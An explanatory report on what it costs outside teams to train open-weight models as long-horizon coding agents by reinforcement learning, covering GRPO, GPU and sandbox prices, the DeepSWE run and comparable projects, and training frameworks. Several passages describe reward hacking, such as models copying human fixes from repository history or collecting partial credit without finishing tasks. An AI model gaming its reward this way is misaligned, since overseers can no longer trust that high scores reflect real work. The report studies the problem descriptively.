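# What It Costs an Outside Group to Train an Open-Weight Model as a Long-Horizon Agent

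## What agent training consists of and what has to be paid for

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and train further. Such a model may write good code in a single reply and still fail at a long-horizon task. These tasks need tens to hundreds of dependent actions before anyone can judge success, such as tracing a fault through a large code repository or preparing a financial report from a folder of documents. Agentic reinforcement learning is a common way to improve a model at them. The model attempts a task with real tools, a program scores the attempt, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Frontier developers train their own models this way. An outside group, meaning a team that did not build the model and works from the released weights, can do the same if it can pay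 for the GPU time, obtain tasks with reliable scoring, and find people who can keep the training from going wrong.

The cost of agent training affects whether proposed limits on how frontier developers train their models would work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that reinforcement learning can easily leave an agent with goals its designers did not intend, and proposes building a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. A narrower rule would let developers keep using reinforcement learning but forbid them to score models on the outcome of long tasks. Either limit would apply only to the developer, so once the weights are released, any team with enough money and skill could add the missing training. The limit would cause little delay if that training costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, but it would stop nearly everyone if the work takes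 tens of millions and engineers with rare skills.

### One training update

A training run repeats a cycle, called an update, many times. NVIDIA's guide for teams that want to train long-running agents lists seven parts of this cycle: the model, the task, the model's actions, the environment that executes them, the verifier that scores the result, the sampled attempts, and the change to the weights.

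The training program first draws a batch of tasks, for example 64. Each task has an instruction and a grader, the program that turns an attempt into a reward. Each task also belongs to an environment, the software world in which the model acts. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, describe the usual coding setup as a repository fixed at one commit with failing tests, an operating system and tools, and a grader that reruns the tests at the end. For every attempt, the program then starts a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own copy of the repository. Eight attempts at each of 64 tasks need 512 sandboxes.

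Next, the generating GPUs produce the attempts. The model reads the instruction and writes a command. The harness is a program that gives the model its tools and passes messages back and forth. It runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, text or time. The complete record of model outputs and tool results is called a rollout. NVIDIA counts rollouts and weight updates as the two workloads that make up the computing bill, and rollouts become more expensive with each additional tool call and turn.

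When an attempt ends, the grader scores it. NVIDIA recommends starting with the simplest reward, 1 if the work passes and 0 if it does not, and adding partial credit only where it measures real progress, because a model can learn to collect partial credit without finishing the task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In coding, a model may find the human fix in later commits in the repository's history and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it takes many iterations to achieve. NVIDIA also advises running the grader on 50 to 100 outputs and checking the scores by hand before training starts, which costs little compared with a wasted run.

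The training program now compares the eight attempts at each task. Many projects do this with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, or with a variant of it. If rᵢ is the reward of attempt i among n attempts at the same task, the advantage of that attempt is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the n rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure one of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The program then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the six failures, in proportion to the advantages. A rare success counts for more: if only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. Clipping, a limit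 on how much a token's changed probability can count, keeps the model from lurching after a lucky batch. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO uses the average of the eight attempts for that purpose, so a team has less software to build and less to hold in GPU memory.

A single number covers every step of an attempt, so if a successful repair took 60 commands and ten were useless, the program reinforces those ten along with the rest. The useful steps separate from the useless ones only over many attempts. It is worse when all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from them, though the GPUs and sandboxes cost the same. For a task the model solves with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% at p = 50%, 43% at 10% and 85% at 2%. At 2%, a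 team pays on average for nearly seven sets of eight attempts to get one that teaches the model anything.

This is why the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and why a team might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. For the same reason, the cost of training depends on the starting model, which is the released model before the outside group trains it. A weak starting model fails most long tasks every time, so the group pays for attempts that teach the model nothing. Supervised fine-tuning can help with this. It trains a model to imitate recorded examples, here the successful attempts of another model, and a single good recording is enough to learn from, whereas GRPO needs several attempts with different scores. For tool-using agents, NVIDIA accordingly suggests supervised fine-tuning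 if the model needs it, then GRPO, then a look at the failures, then another round.

Last, the program sends the new weights to the generating GPUs, so that the next attempts come from the improved model. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, this copies 64 gigabytes after every update. Running the steps strictly in order leaves expensive hardware idle, because the training GPUs wait for the slowest of the 512 attempts and the generating GPUs then wait for training to finish. Asynchronous training avoids much of this waiting by generating new attempts while the model is still learning from the last ones, but some attempts then come from slightly older weights.

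### The cost identity

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. The GPU bill of a run follows from counting attempts:

GPU cost = updates × tasks per update × attempts per task × GPU-hours per attempt × price of a GPU-hour

The full cost adds sandbox time, the making of tasks, staff, and failed runs.

The GPU-hours per attempt must include all the GPU time the team rents, including time spent generating the attempt, the attempt's share of the weight update, and idle time. If a project reports only how many GPUs it used and for how long, multiplying the two gives the total GPU-hours without counting attempts. The factors also affect one another. A team can halve the attempts per task to save money, but more sets of attempts on hard tasks will then have identical scores, and the team may need more updates to reach the same performance.

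Failed runs are easy to leave out because accounts of finished projects tend to describe the run that worked. A team that throws away two full runs for each one it keeps pays three times the GPU bill that the identity gives for the successful run. Staff time is even harder to work out from a technical paper. It also trades off against the other items, since a skilled team wastes fewer runs and an unskilled one can avoid some problems by paying for hosted services.

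### Prices in late 2026

The Nvidia processors that matter for most projects are the H100 and H200, from the older Hopper generation, and the newer B200. Their median posted on-demand prices across cloud providers in November 2026 were $3.92 per GPU-hour for the H100, $4.61 for the H200 and $7.99 for the B200 (Sarı, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, 2026). All conversions to dollars below use these prices.

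Individual sellers' prices fall both above and below these figures. Modal, which rents out GPUs and sandboxes by the second, charged close to the median for the Hopper chips in October. Nebius, a specialist GPU cloud, raised its rates by 17 to 21% from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells fixed periods of GPU time in advance, and its rates in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* were the highest of the four in August.

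| GPU | Median of listings, Nov 2026 (Sarı) | Modal, Oct 2026 | Nebius, from 1 Oct 2026 | AWS blocks in the US, Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.92 | $3.95 | $4.50 | $5.19 |
| H200 | $4.61 | $4.54 | $5.40 | $5.97–6.87 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $6.25 | $8.50 | $12.36 |

AWS then raised these rates by about 15% in early October, according to finanzen.net's *Amazon-Aktie* (2026). The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives $5.97 for an H100.

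Advertised prices are also not what everyone pays. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while a sample of advertised rates had a median of $3.53. For the H200 and B200, advertised prices may instead be too low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put "implied" prices on 28 November at $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200 and $9.52 for the B200, but did not name the index it used. The AWS rate is a little over twice the lowest of these H100 prices, so a dollar estimate for any project is uncertain by at least that factor. The GPU-hours behind the estimate are less uncertain, though a B200 does more computation in an hour than an H100.

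Most projects from 2025 paid less for GPU time than a conversion at today's prices suggests. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put the H100 composite at $2.79 in July 2025. Rents rose steeply in 2026, especially for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200.

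A posted price also doesn't guarantee that a machine is available. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings, though many of the rest gave no stock status. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027, and InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) adds that AWS customers reported trouble getting even ordinary machines on demand. A team that wants eight GPUs for a week can compare providers, but one that wants several hundred for a month is competing with buyers who signed contracts a year earlier. Interruptible machines cost about 46% less than on-demand ones in Sarı's comparison, but using them requires training software that can save its state and restart.

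Sandboxes run on ordinary processors and cost far less. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* listed hourly rates in August 2026 of $0.0504 per virtual processor and $0.0162 per gibibyte of memory. Modal's October rates work out to about $0.071 and $0.024. A sandbox with two virtual processors and four gibibytes, enough for many code repositories, costs 17 cents an hour at E2B and 24 cents at Modal, so $0.20 is a fair round figure for conversions. The same processors and memory rented as a bare machine from Nebius cost about 5 cents an hour, but the team must run the containers itself. Plan limits can become a constraint before price does. Modal's free plan allows 100 containers at once, too few for the batch of 512 attempts described above, while its $250-a-month plan allows 5,000.

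A hypothetical run shows how the costs compare. A hundred updates, each with 64 tasks and eight attempts per task, make 51,200 attempts. If each attempt takes a tenth of an H100-hour, the run uses 5,120 GPU-hours and costs about $20,000. If each attempt also keeps a sandbox open for a quarter of an hour, the sandboxes add about $2,600. A little over five weeks of work by an engineer on $200,000 a year costs as much as the GPUs. If the team had to buy a thousand new tasks at the $200 to $2,000 each that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, the tasks would cost ten to a hundred times as much as the GPUs.

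For frontier developers, by contrast, computing costs more than the tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in computing per reinforcement learning task, compared with $20 of GPU time per task in the invented run. At $2,400 a task, even careful task-making adds modestly to the bill, and a bad task wastes computing worth more than the task itself. Developers also train at a larger scale. NVIDIA generated about 1.2 million rollouts in training its open model Nemotron 3 Super, more than twenty times as many as in the example. A small outside team's costs depend heavily on whether somebody has already published tasks it can use.

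### SWE-bench Verified, the common yardstick

Most coding projects measure the results of training with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python repositories. For each problem, the model receives the text of a real issue and the repository as it stood before the human fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The problem counts as solved only if the changed code passes all the tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, as well as all the regression tests that passed before and should still pass. The model does not see either set of tests. Projects usually report pass@1, the share of problems solved on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs.

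OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, whose tests rejected many correct repairs. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct repair could lack. For example, the tests for one problem from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails.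 In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was missing from the description.

The answers had also leaked into training data. OpenAI used one model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized details, and each reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some problems. The best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would mostly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

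The audit also gives a sense of what graders cost. Choosing the 500 problems took roughly 5,000 expert reviews, and about 82 of the problems were still defective. An outside group that builds its own coding tasks has to account for the same kind of error in its rewards, where a faulty test penalizes the model for correct work.

The benchmark is still usable for comparing a model before and after training. The 82 defective problems are about 16% of the set, so a model that has not memorised the answers should have trouble scoring much above 84%, and a model that moves from 25% to 45% is well below that. The starting version was tested on the same defective problems and had the same leaked fixes in its training data. If the team keeps the harness and the limits on each attempt unchanged, and keeps the benchmark's problems out of its training tasks, most of the difference must come from the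 training.

A higher benchmark score after training may not come entirely from new skill at repairing code. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the harness, since a starting model that formats its commands wrongly will fail problems it could otherwise solve. Training may also make a model better at recalling fixes it had already memorised. Small gains are unreliable because, with 500 problems and a score near 50%, chance alone gives a single run a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Comparisons between projects are even less reliable, because the starting model, the harness and the number of steps allowed usually all differ.

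## DeepSWE: a coding agent trained on 64 GPUs in six days

In July 2025 Agentica, a research team at Berkeley, and Together AI, a company that rents out GPUs and hosts open-weight models, released a coding agent named DeepSWE-Preview. They trained it from Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, using only reinforcement learning. According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the training took six days on 64 H100s, or 9,216 GPU-hours, and raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42% in 200 updates. The two teams published the tasks, code and training logs along with the weights, so the cost of this run is easier to estimate than most. DeepSWE is also the name of a separate coding benchmark from 2026.

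### Tasks, reward and result

The team used about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public collection of coding environments that two team members had built earlier. The team left out every repository that also appears in SWE-bench Verified, such as the algebra library sympy. Each task has its own Docker image, a packaged copy of the repository with everything it needs to run. The model had four tools: a shell, a search command, a file editor and a command to submit its work.

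An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the changed code passed a selected sample of the project's tests, including regression tests, and 0 if it failed any of them or exceeded the time limit. To keep training fast, the team allowed five minutes for testing, compared with 30 in the official benchmark.

The team also made several changes to GRPO. It stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and it compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven instead of all eight. If two of eight attempts pass, a success gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a failure gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. If only one passes, its advantage is 1, where standard GRPO would give it 2.65. The team also excluded from the weight update every attempt that hit its limit on text, steps or time. A model can make a correct repair by chance, then keep editing files at random until it hits a limit. If the tests still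 pass, ordinary GRPO reinforces the random editing too. In a trial on the smaller Qwen3-14B, excluding such attempts prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

Together AI's announcement leads with a score of 59%, obtained by having the model make 16 attempts at each problem and using a selection procedure to pick one. The procedure combines a second model that judges finished repairs with a third that writes extra tests and favours the repair that passes most of them. With eight attempts, the score is 57.9%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 71.0% of the problems, which is the highest score any selection procedure could reach with those attempts. The effect of training is better measured by comparing the starting model's 23% with the trained model's pass@1 score, which averaged 42.2% over 16 runs.

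### What the GPU time cost

Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. The cost identity then gives:

200 updates × 64 tasks × 8 attempts = 102,400 attempts

9,216 GPU-hours / 102,400 attempts = 0.09 GPU-hours, or 5.4 GPU-minutes, per attempt

102,400 attempts × 0.09 GPU-hours × $3.92 = about $36,100

An attempt therefore cost about 35 cents in GPU time, and an update took 43 minutes and cost $181. The model attempted each task about 23 times over the whole run, which comes to $8 of GPU time per task, far less than the $2,400 that Mechanize estimated for frontier developers. At the lowest and highest H100 prices given earlier, the whole run would cost between $25,000 and $55,000.

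Sandboxes add less to the cost. The team stopped generation after 20 minutes and testing after five, so each attempt could use a sandbox for about 25 minutes at most. At 20 cents an hour, sandboxes for the 102,400 attempts cost no more than about $8,500, and probably much less.

The unsuccessful experiments may have used more compute than the final run. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without their reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to each of the four models. None had improved after 100 updates. If those updates were as large as those in the final run, the four experiments together used about 18,400 GPU-hours, twice as many as the final run. The team also tried two other public task sets, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, but saw little improvement, often because the model failed every attempt at a task. Training Qwen3-32B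 with its reasoning mode switched off did not help much either.

Other groups report smaller overheads. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes about 1,000 of the original study's 48,000 H100-hours, or 2%, to failed runs, pilots and calibration. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) reports that preliminary and discarded runs added about 30% to 5,760 GPU-hours. Both studies compared many runs, and most runs in such a study go into the results whether or not they improve the model. A team that only wants one good agent has to count every unsuccessful experiment as overhead.

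### Containers and people

Each update started 512 containers at once, and the team ran several experiments in parallel, so thousands of containers were open at any moment. The load eventually crashed Docker, the program that starts and stops containers. The team then moved to Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines. Each machine had about 200 processor cores and over six terabytes of fast disk. The team stored the task images on these disks in advance so that containers would start quickly. The cluster could grow beyond 1,000 cores, and it removed machines that had been mostly idle for about 20 minutes.

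Together AI credits eight of the 17 authors with major contributions. Michael Luo trained the model, wrote the code connecting R2E-Gym to Kubernetes, and sped up rLLM, Agentica's training software, which Sijun Tan and Colin Cai had designed. Naman Jain and Jaskirat Singh built R2E-Gym, filtered the tasks, designed the harness, and trained the models that choose among attempts. Three Together AI employees, Ameen Patel, Qingyang Wu and Alpay Ariyak, helped lead the project, ran the evaluations, and kept the GPUs and the Kubernetes cluster working. If each of the eight had spent one month on the project at $200,000 a year, their time would have cost about $133,000, nearly four times the GPU bill.

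Much of that labour went into the environments, the Kubernetes link and the training software, all of which other teams can now download. A second group would also not have to discover for itself that Docker fails at this scale. In June 2025, *Skywork-SWE* (2025) described another coding agent, trained purely by imitation, and left reinforcement learning for later as an "engineering-intensive task". DeepSWE's team had done most of that engineering when it released the agent a month later.

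Reusing the recipe still takes work. SpeedyLabsAI's *SA-SWE-32B* is an independent attempt to reproduce a later Berkeley run on the same tasks. Its published versions come from early in training and behave much like the original Qwen3-32B. SpeedyLabsAI also publishes a journal of every failure and fix.

### What other groups spent

That later run took half the GPU time. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from Berkeley and the software company Anyscale trained Qwen3-32B on the same 4,500 tasks in 4,601 H100-hours, raising the model's score from 24.4% to 39.4%. The run used 125 updates of 512 attempts, for a total of 64,000 attempts averaging 4.3 GPU-minutes each. It took less GPU time because it needed 37% fewer updates and each attempt used 20% less GPU time.

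The team needed fewer updates partly because it gave the model a better search tool, which finds functions and classes by their place in the code's structure and suggests what to search for next. With only a shell, as many as 50 of 64 tasks in a batch went unsolved, and the model learned little from them. Each attempt also took less GPU time because the software started containers and ran tests for some attempts while the GPUs generated others. This kept the GPUs about 90% busy and made generation 1.55 times as fast as with simpler scheduling.

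Cao and colleagues also retested DeepSWE in a plain harness with just a shell and a file editor. It scored 36.4%, almost six points below its published result, while their own model scored 39.4% in the same harness. Chance could account for a three-point gap on 500 problems, so the two runs are best treated as equally successful. The training did not carry over strongly to other kinds of work. The score rose from 15.8% to 17.0% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, and from 13.75% to 16.25% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, or two more tasks out of 80.

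*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger run by Nebius, the GPU cloud whose prices appear above. The team started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older and bigger Alibaba model that solved only 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was formatting, as it would describe the right edit but then write the command in a form the harness could not read, or write several commands at once. The team let it try 7,249 tasks ten times each, collected 6,548 successful attempts, and fine-tuned the model on them, which raised the score to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.7%, and a second stage with longer attempts raised it to 39.0%.

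The Nebius team used 128 H200s but does not say how long the run took, so its total GPU-hours can only be estimated. The cluster would cost about $14,200 a day at the median price, and in three days it uses as many GPU-hours as DeepSWE did altogether. The team ran more than 100 iterations, with 3,000 attempts per iteration in the first stage and 1,000 in the second. If GPU time per attempt grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a hundred iterations would have taken between 20,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, or $90,000 to $280,000. This estimate is rough, and the longer attempts in the second stage would raise it.

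Two findings by Golubev and colleagues at Nebius show how much depends on skilled staff. Midway through training, the team upgraded vLLM, the program that generates the attempts, and the new version excluded unlikely tokens by default. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten iterations, because the training formula assumes that attempts come from the model's full range of choices. Performance recovered once the team found the cause and removed the restriction. The team also disagrees with DeepSWE's choice to ignore attempts that hit a limit. They argue that many of these attempts come from a model stuck in a loop, so ignoring them leaves looping unpenalized and may make it more frequent. Cao's team also ignored such attempts and still got a good result, so the best treatment may depend on the model and the harness.

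At the small end, *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of about 288 GPU-hours each. The researchers, from Princeton and UC Davis, used one machine with four H200s for three days per run. A run costs about $1,300, which a university group or a single person could afford. Ordinary GRPO added only 1.2 points to one 8-billion-parameter model and 1.4 to another, a gain of six or seven problems out of 500, which could be chance. The researchers' own method, which also trains the model to recognise which record of an attempt led to a given repair, added 2.0 and 3.6 points.

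| Run | Who ran it | Starting model | GPU-hours | Cost at median prices, Nov 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Agentica (Berkeley) and Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 9,216 (H100) | $36,100 | 23% → 42.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | Berkeley and Anyscale | Qwen3-32B | 4,601 (H100) | $18,000 | 24.4% → 39.4% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Nebius | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | not reported (128 H200s) | $14,200 a day | 11.4% → 39.0% |
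| Xu and colleagues, plain GRPO | Princeton and UC Davis | Qwen3-8B | 288 (H200) | $1,300 | 5.0% → 6.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, plain GRPO | Princeton and UC Davis | Klear-AgentForge-8B | 288 (H200) | $1,300 | 26.6% → 28.0% |

The scores in different rows are not comparable, because even the same model scored differently in different teams' tests. Unmodified Qwen3-32B got 23% in DeepSWE's harness and 24.4% in Cao's. The Nebius team measured 20.4% with the reasoning mode off, and Xu's team measured only 8.4% in a harness that offers nothing but a shell. Prices also depend on who is paying, and the groups that trained the larger models had GPU suppliers on the team or supporting it. Together AI and Nebius sell GPU time, and Cao's team thanks Anyscale, Amazon and Lambda, among others, for computing support. A team without such backing would have to pay something like the prices in the table,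 though Arctic-SWE, a later project, used only a single eight-GPU machine.

### Imitation of a larger model

*CoderForge-Preview* (Together AI, February 2026), which shares some contributors with DeepSWE, reached a much higher score from the same Qwen3-32B without any reinforcement learning. Together AI had a far larger open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempt 51,201 coding tasks four to eight times each, then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the 155,144 of 258,134 attempts that passed all the tests. The fine-tuned model scored 59.4% at pass@1, 17 points above DeepSWE and about level with what DeepSWE reached by choosing among 16 attempts. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned the same way scored 43.0%.

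Part of the difference may come from the testing conditions. The CoderForge model ran in a different harness, OpenHands, and may have been trained on some of the code in the benchmark's repositories. Its developers removed training tasks that matched a benchmark problem's text or exact repository version, whereas DeepSWE's team excluded the benchmark's repositories altogether. Together AI puts the score "23.0% above the base model", which could mean that Qwen3-32B started at either 36.4% or 23.0% in this harness. The gain from imitation is 23 points under the first reading, not much more than the 19 points DeepSWE gained, and 36 points under the second.

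Even in 2025, imitation was competitive with reinforcement learning. SWE-agent-LM-32B, trained on 5,016 attempts by Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 38% in Cao's plain harness, while DeepSWE scored 36.4%. A group that only wanted a coding agent of that quality did not need reinforcement learning.

Generating the CoderForge attempts cost $130,000. The large model wrote 2.9 billion tokens but read 452 billion, because it receives the whole record of an attempt again before each new command. This rereading accounted for nearly four-fifths of the cost, even at a discounted rate for text the model had already processed. An attempt cost 50 cents on average, compared with 35 cents in DeepSWE's run. Dividing the CoderForge total by only the attempts that passed gives 84 cents each.

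Together AI trained the 32B model on 64 H100s but does not say for how long. Using the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each training token, the three passes over 6.7 billion tokens took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. That is roughly 2,900 H100-hours at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, and handling very long records could double it. The fine-tuning therefore cost an estimated $11,000 to $23,000. The attempts are free to download, so another group repeating the result would pay only for the fine-tuning. It would also need no sandboxes until it tested the finished model, and it would avoid the unstable training that took up so much of the Nebius team's attention.

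Imitation needs a capable teacher, however. DeepSWE and the Nebius agent learned from their own attempts, while the CoderForge model copied skills that Alibaba had already paid to put into a larger model. A limit on developers' training would slowly reduce the supply of new teachers, although the weights and recorded attempts already in circulation would remain. Imitation also offers no obvious way to go far beyond the teacher. Together AI planned to improve the CoderForge model further with reinforcement learning, but the four earlier experiments that tried this after Claude imitation suggest it doesn't always work. The Nebius run first trained a model on its own successes, then gained another 18.5 points from reinforcement learning.

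### The starting model

All these budgets cover further training of a model that somebody else has already trained at much greater expense. Results from two 8B models that Xu's team trained with the same GPU budget and GRPO procedure show how much that earlier training matters. Klear-AgentForge-8B, which another team had already fine-tuned for agentic coding, started at 26.6%, and Qwen3-8B started at 5.0%. After training, the gap was still almost 22 points.

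GRPO accounts for some of this because it learns by comparing the rewards of different attempts at the same task. If every task were equally hard, all eight attempts would get the same reward 66% of the time at a pass rate of 5%, but only 8% of the time at 26.6%. The weaker model would need nearly three times as many attempts to produce the same number of useful comparisons. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the actual waste differs, but DeepSWE had this kind of trouble with SWE-smith and SWE-Gym.

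An outside group can also get a better agent by downloading a newer model than by doing its own training. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a code-specialized model from Alibaba, scored 45.0% in Cao's plain harness with no further training, ahead of both DeepSWE and the Berkeley team's own model. In the Nebius harness, the July 2025 release of Qwen3-235B scored 46.9%, compared with 39.0% for the 72B model Nebius trained on 128 GPUs.

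It is hard to tell from work on recent releases how much an outside group would have to spend if developers stopped training their models on long tasks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a study of reward hacking, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), from Meta and two French institutions, chose models from before the reinforcement learning stage so that they could measure that stage's effect alone. They found no public version of their 7B model from before that stage with reasoning ability, so they had to make one by fine-tuning the base model. DeepSWE's training cost $36,000 and added 19 points, but it started from a model that already solved almost a quarter of the benchmark and could reason at length. The same recipe did little when the DeepSWE team switched that reasoning off.

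## Open training software and hosted services: verl, OpenRLHF, TRL and their successors

An outside group can download training software for free or pay a company to run it. In rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, the script that launches training is under 30 lines long and specifies the agent, environment, training tasks, test problems and settings file. The developers still recommend a Kubernetes cluster like the one the DeepSWE team used, and warn that a simulated cluster on a single computer is not enough for a full run.

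### The parts of a training framework

A training framework joins two programs that use GPUs differently. The generation engine, commonly vLLM or SGLang, holds the weights and generates tokens for many attempts at once. The training engine holds the weights too, along with a gradient for every parameter and the running averages used to set the size of each weight change. With common settings, it stores about 16 bytes per parameter in total, or 512 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 64 gigabytes for the weights alone. The training engine therefore needs at least seven 80-gigabyte H100s, while the generation engine can fit the model on one or two. After each update, the framework collects the pieces of the new weights and rearranges them for generation.

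The framework must also track which tokens the model wrote. A rollout mixes the model's commands with test output, file listings and error messages, and training should change the probability of the commands only. The framework therefore marks each of the model's tokens with a 1 and each tool token with a 0, and multiplies each token's loss by its mark. Without this mask, a successful attempt would also train the model to predict long stretches of other people's code. Tools often return more text than the model writes, so tool tokens could dominate the update.

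These records have to be exact. A model works with numbered tokens, but a harness passes text, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. If the model generated "unrelated" as "un" and "related", but the framework later turns the text back into a single token, the trainer adjusts the probability of a token the model never generated. Storing the original token numbers prevents this.

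Even with exact records, the two engines give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they round and order their calculations differently. A common correction multiplies each token's contribution by min(c, π/μ), where π is its probability under the model in training, μ is its probability when the model wrote it, and c is a cap. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues set the cap at 5 in *PipelineRL* (2025).

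Sandboxes fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as a full disk or a container that never starts. If the framework scores such an attempt 0, training discourages whatever the model was doing. The framework can instead repeat the attempt, or drop it from its set of eight and compare the other seven. If 5% of attempts fail this way, about a third of sets would lose at least one, so the framework needs to handle these failures even when the sandboxes are fairly reliable.

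### verl, OpenRLHF and TRL

verl, OpenRLHF and TRL began as tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chat model on people's preferences between answers. PPO, the usual method, keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, a second network called the critic, a reward model that predicts human judgments, and a frozen copy of the original model, used to limit how far the trained model drifts from it. The frameworks differ mainly in where they place these models.

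OpenRLHF can give each model its own GPUs. It uses Ray to distribute work over many machines, vLLM for generation and DeepSpeed for training. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090 gaming cards as supported, and gives a launch command for a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s. In the paper's timings, generation took about half of each training cycle and copying the weights took at most 2.5%. The cycle ran 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as in a rival, DeepSpeed-Chat, which the OpenRLHF team had tuned. The developers later added asynchronous training and multi-turn agents.

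verl, which grew out of work by ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, alternates between generation and training on the same GPUs. *HybridFlow* (2024), which introduced verl, describes an engine that switches the weights between the generation and training layouts without keeping a second copy. The paper reports speeds between 1.53 and 20.57 times those of earlier RLHF systems, depending on the model and the cluster. Later versions of verl support multi-turn tool use, and its documentation covers models from half a billion parameters on one 24-gigabyte GPU to DeepSeek's 671 billion. Long records can still exhaust the memory. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which compares verl with the paper's own system, reports that this happened to verl on a 32-billion-parameter model with records of 32,000 tokens.

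TRL comes from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, describes it as a library for post-training methods such as PPO that supports several GPUs. In 2024 it saved memory by combining the critic with the model being trained, or by training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, and Hu and colleagues listed it as unable to run full PPO training at 70 billion parameters. Hugging Face has since added GRPO, generation through vLLM, and support for tools written as Python functions. TRL can train a small model on one GPU.

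### Systems built for agents

GRPO needs no critic, and a program that runs tests replaces the reward model, so a framework for coding agents has fewer models to place on GPUs. Developers of newer systems have worked on handling slow sandboxes, very long attempts, and agents written by others. Several of these systems also support large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, covers frameworks that train models of up to 405 billion parameters.

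| System and developer | What it adds | Documented scale |
|---|---|---|
| SkyRL (Berkeley and Anyscale) | Starts containers and runs tests for some attempts while the GPUs generate others | 32 billion parameters, in Cao's coding run |
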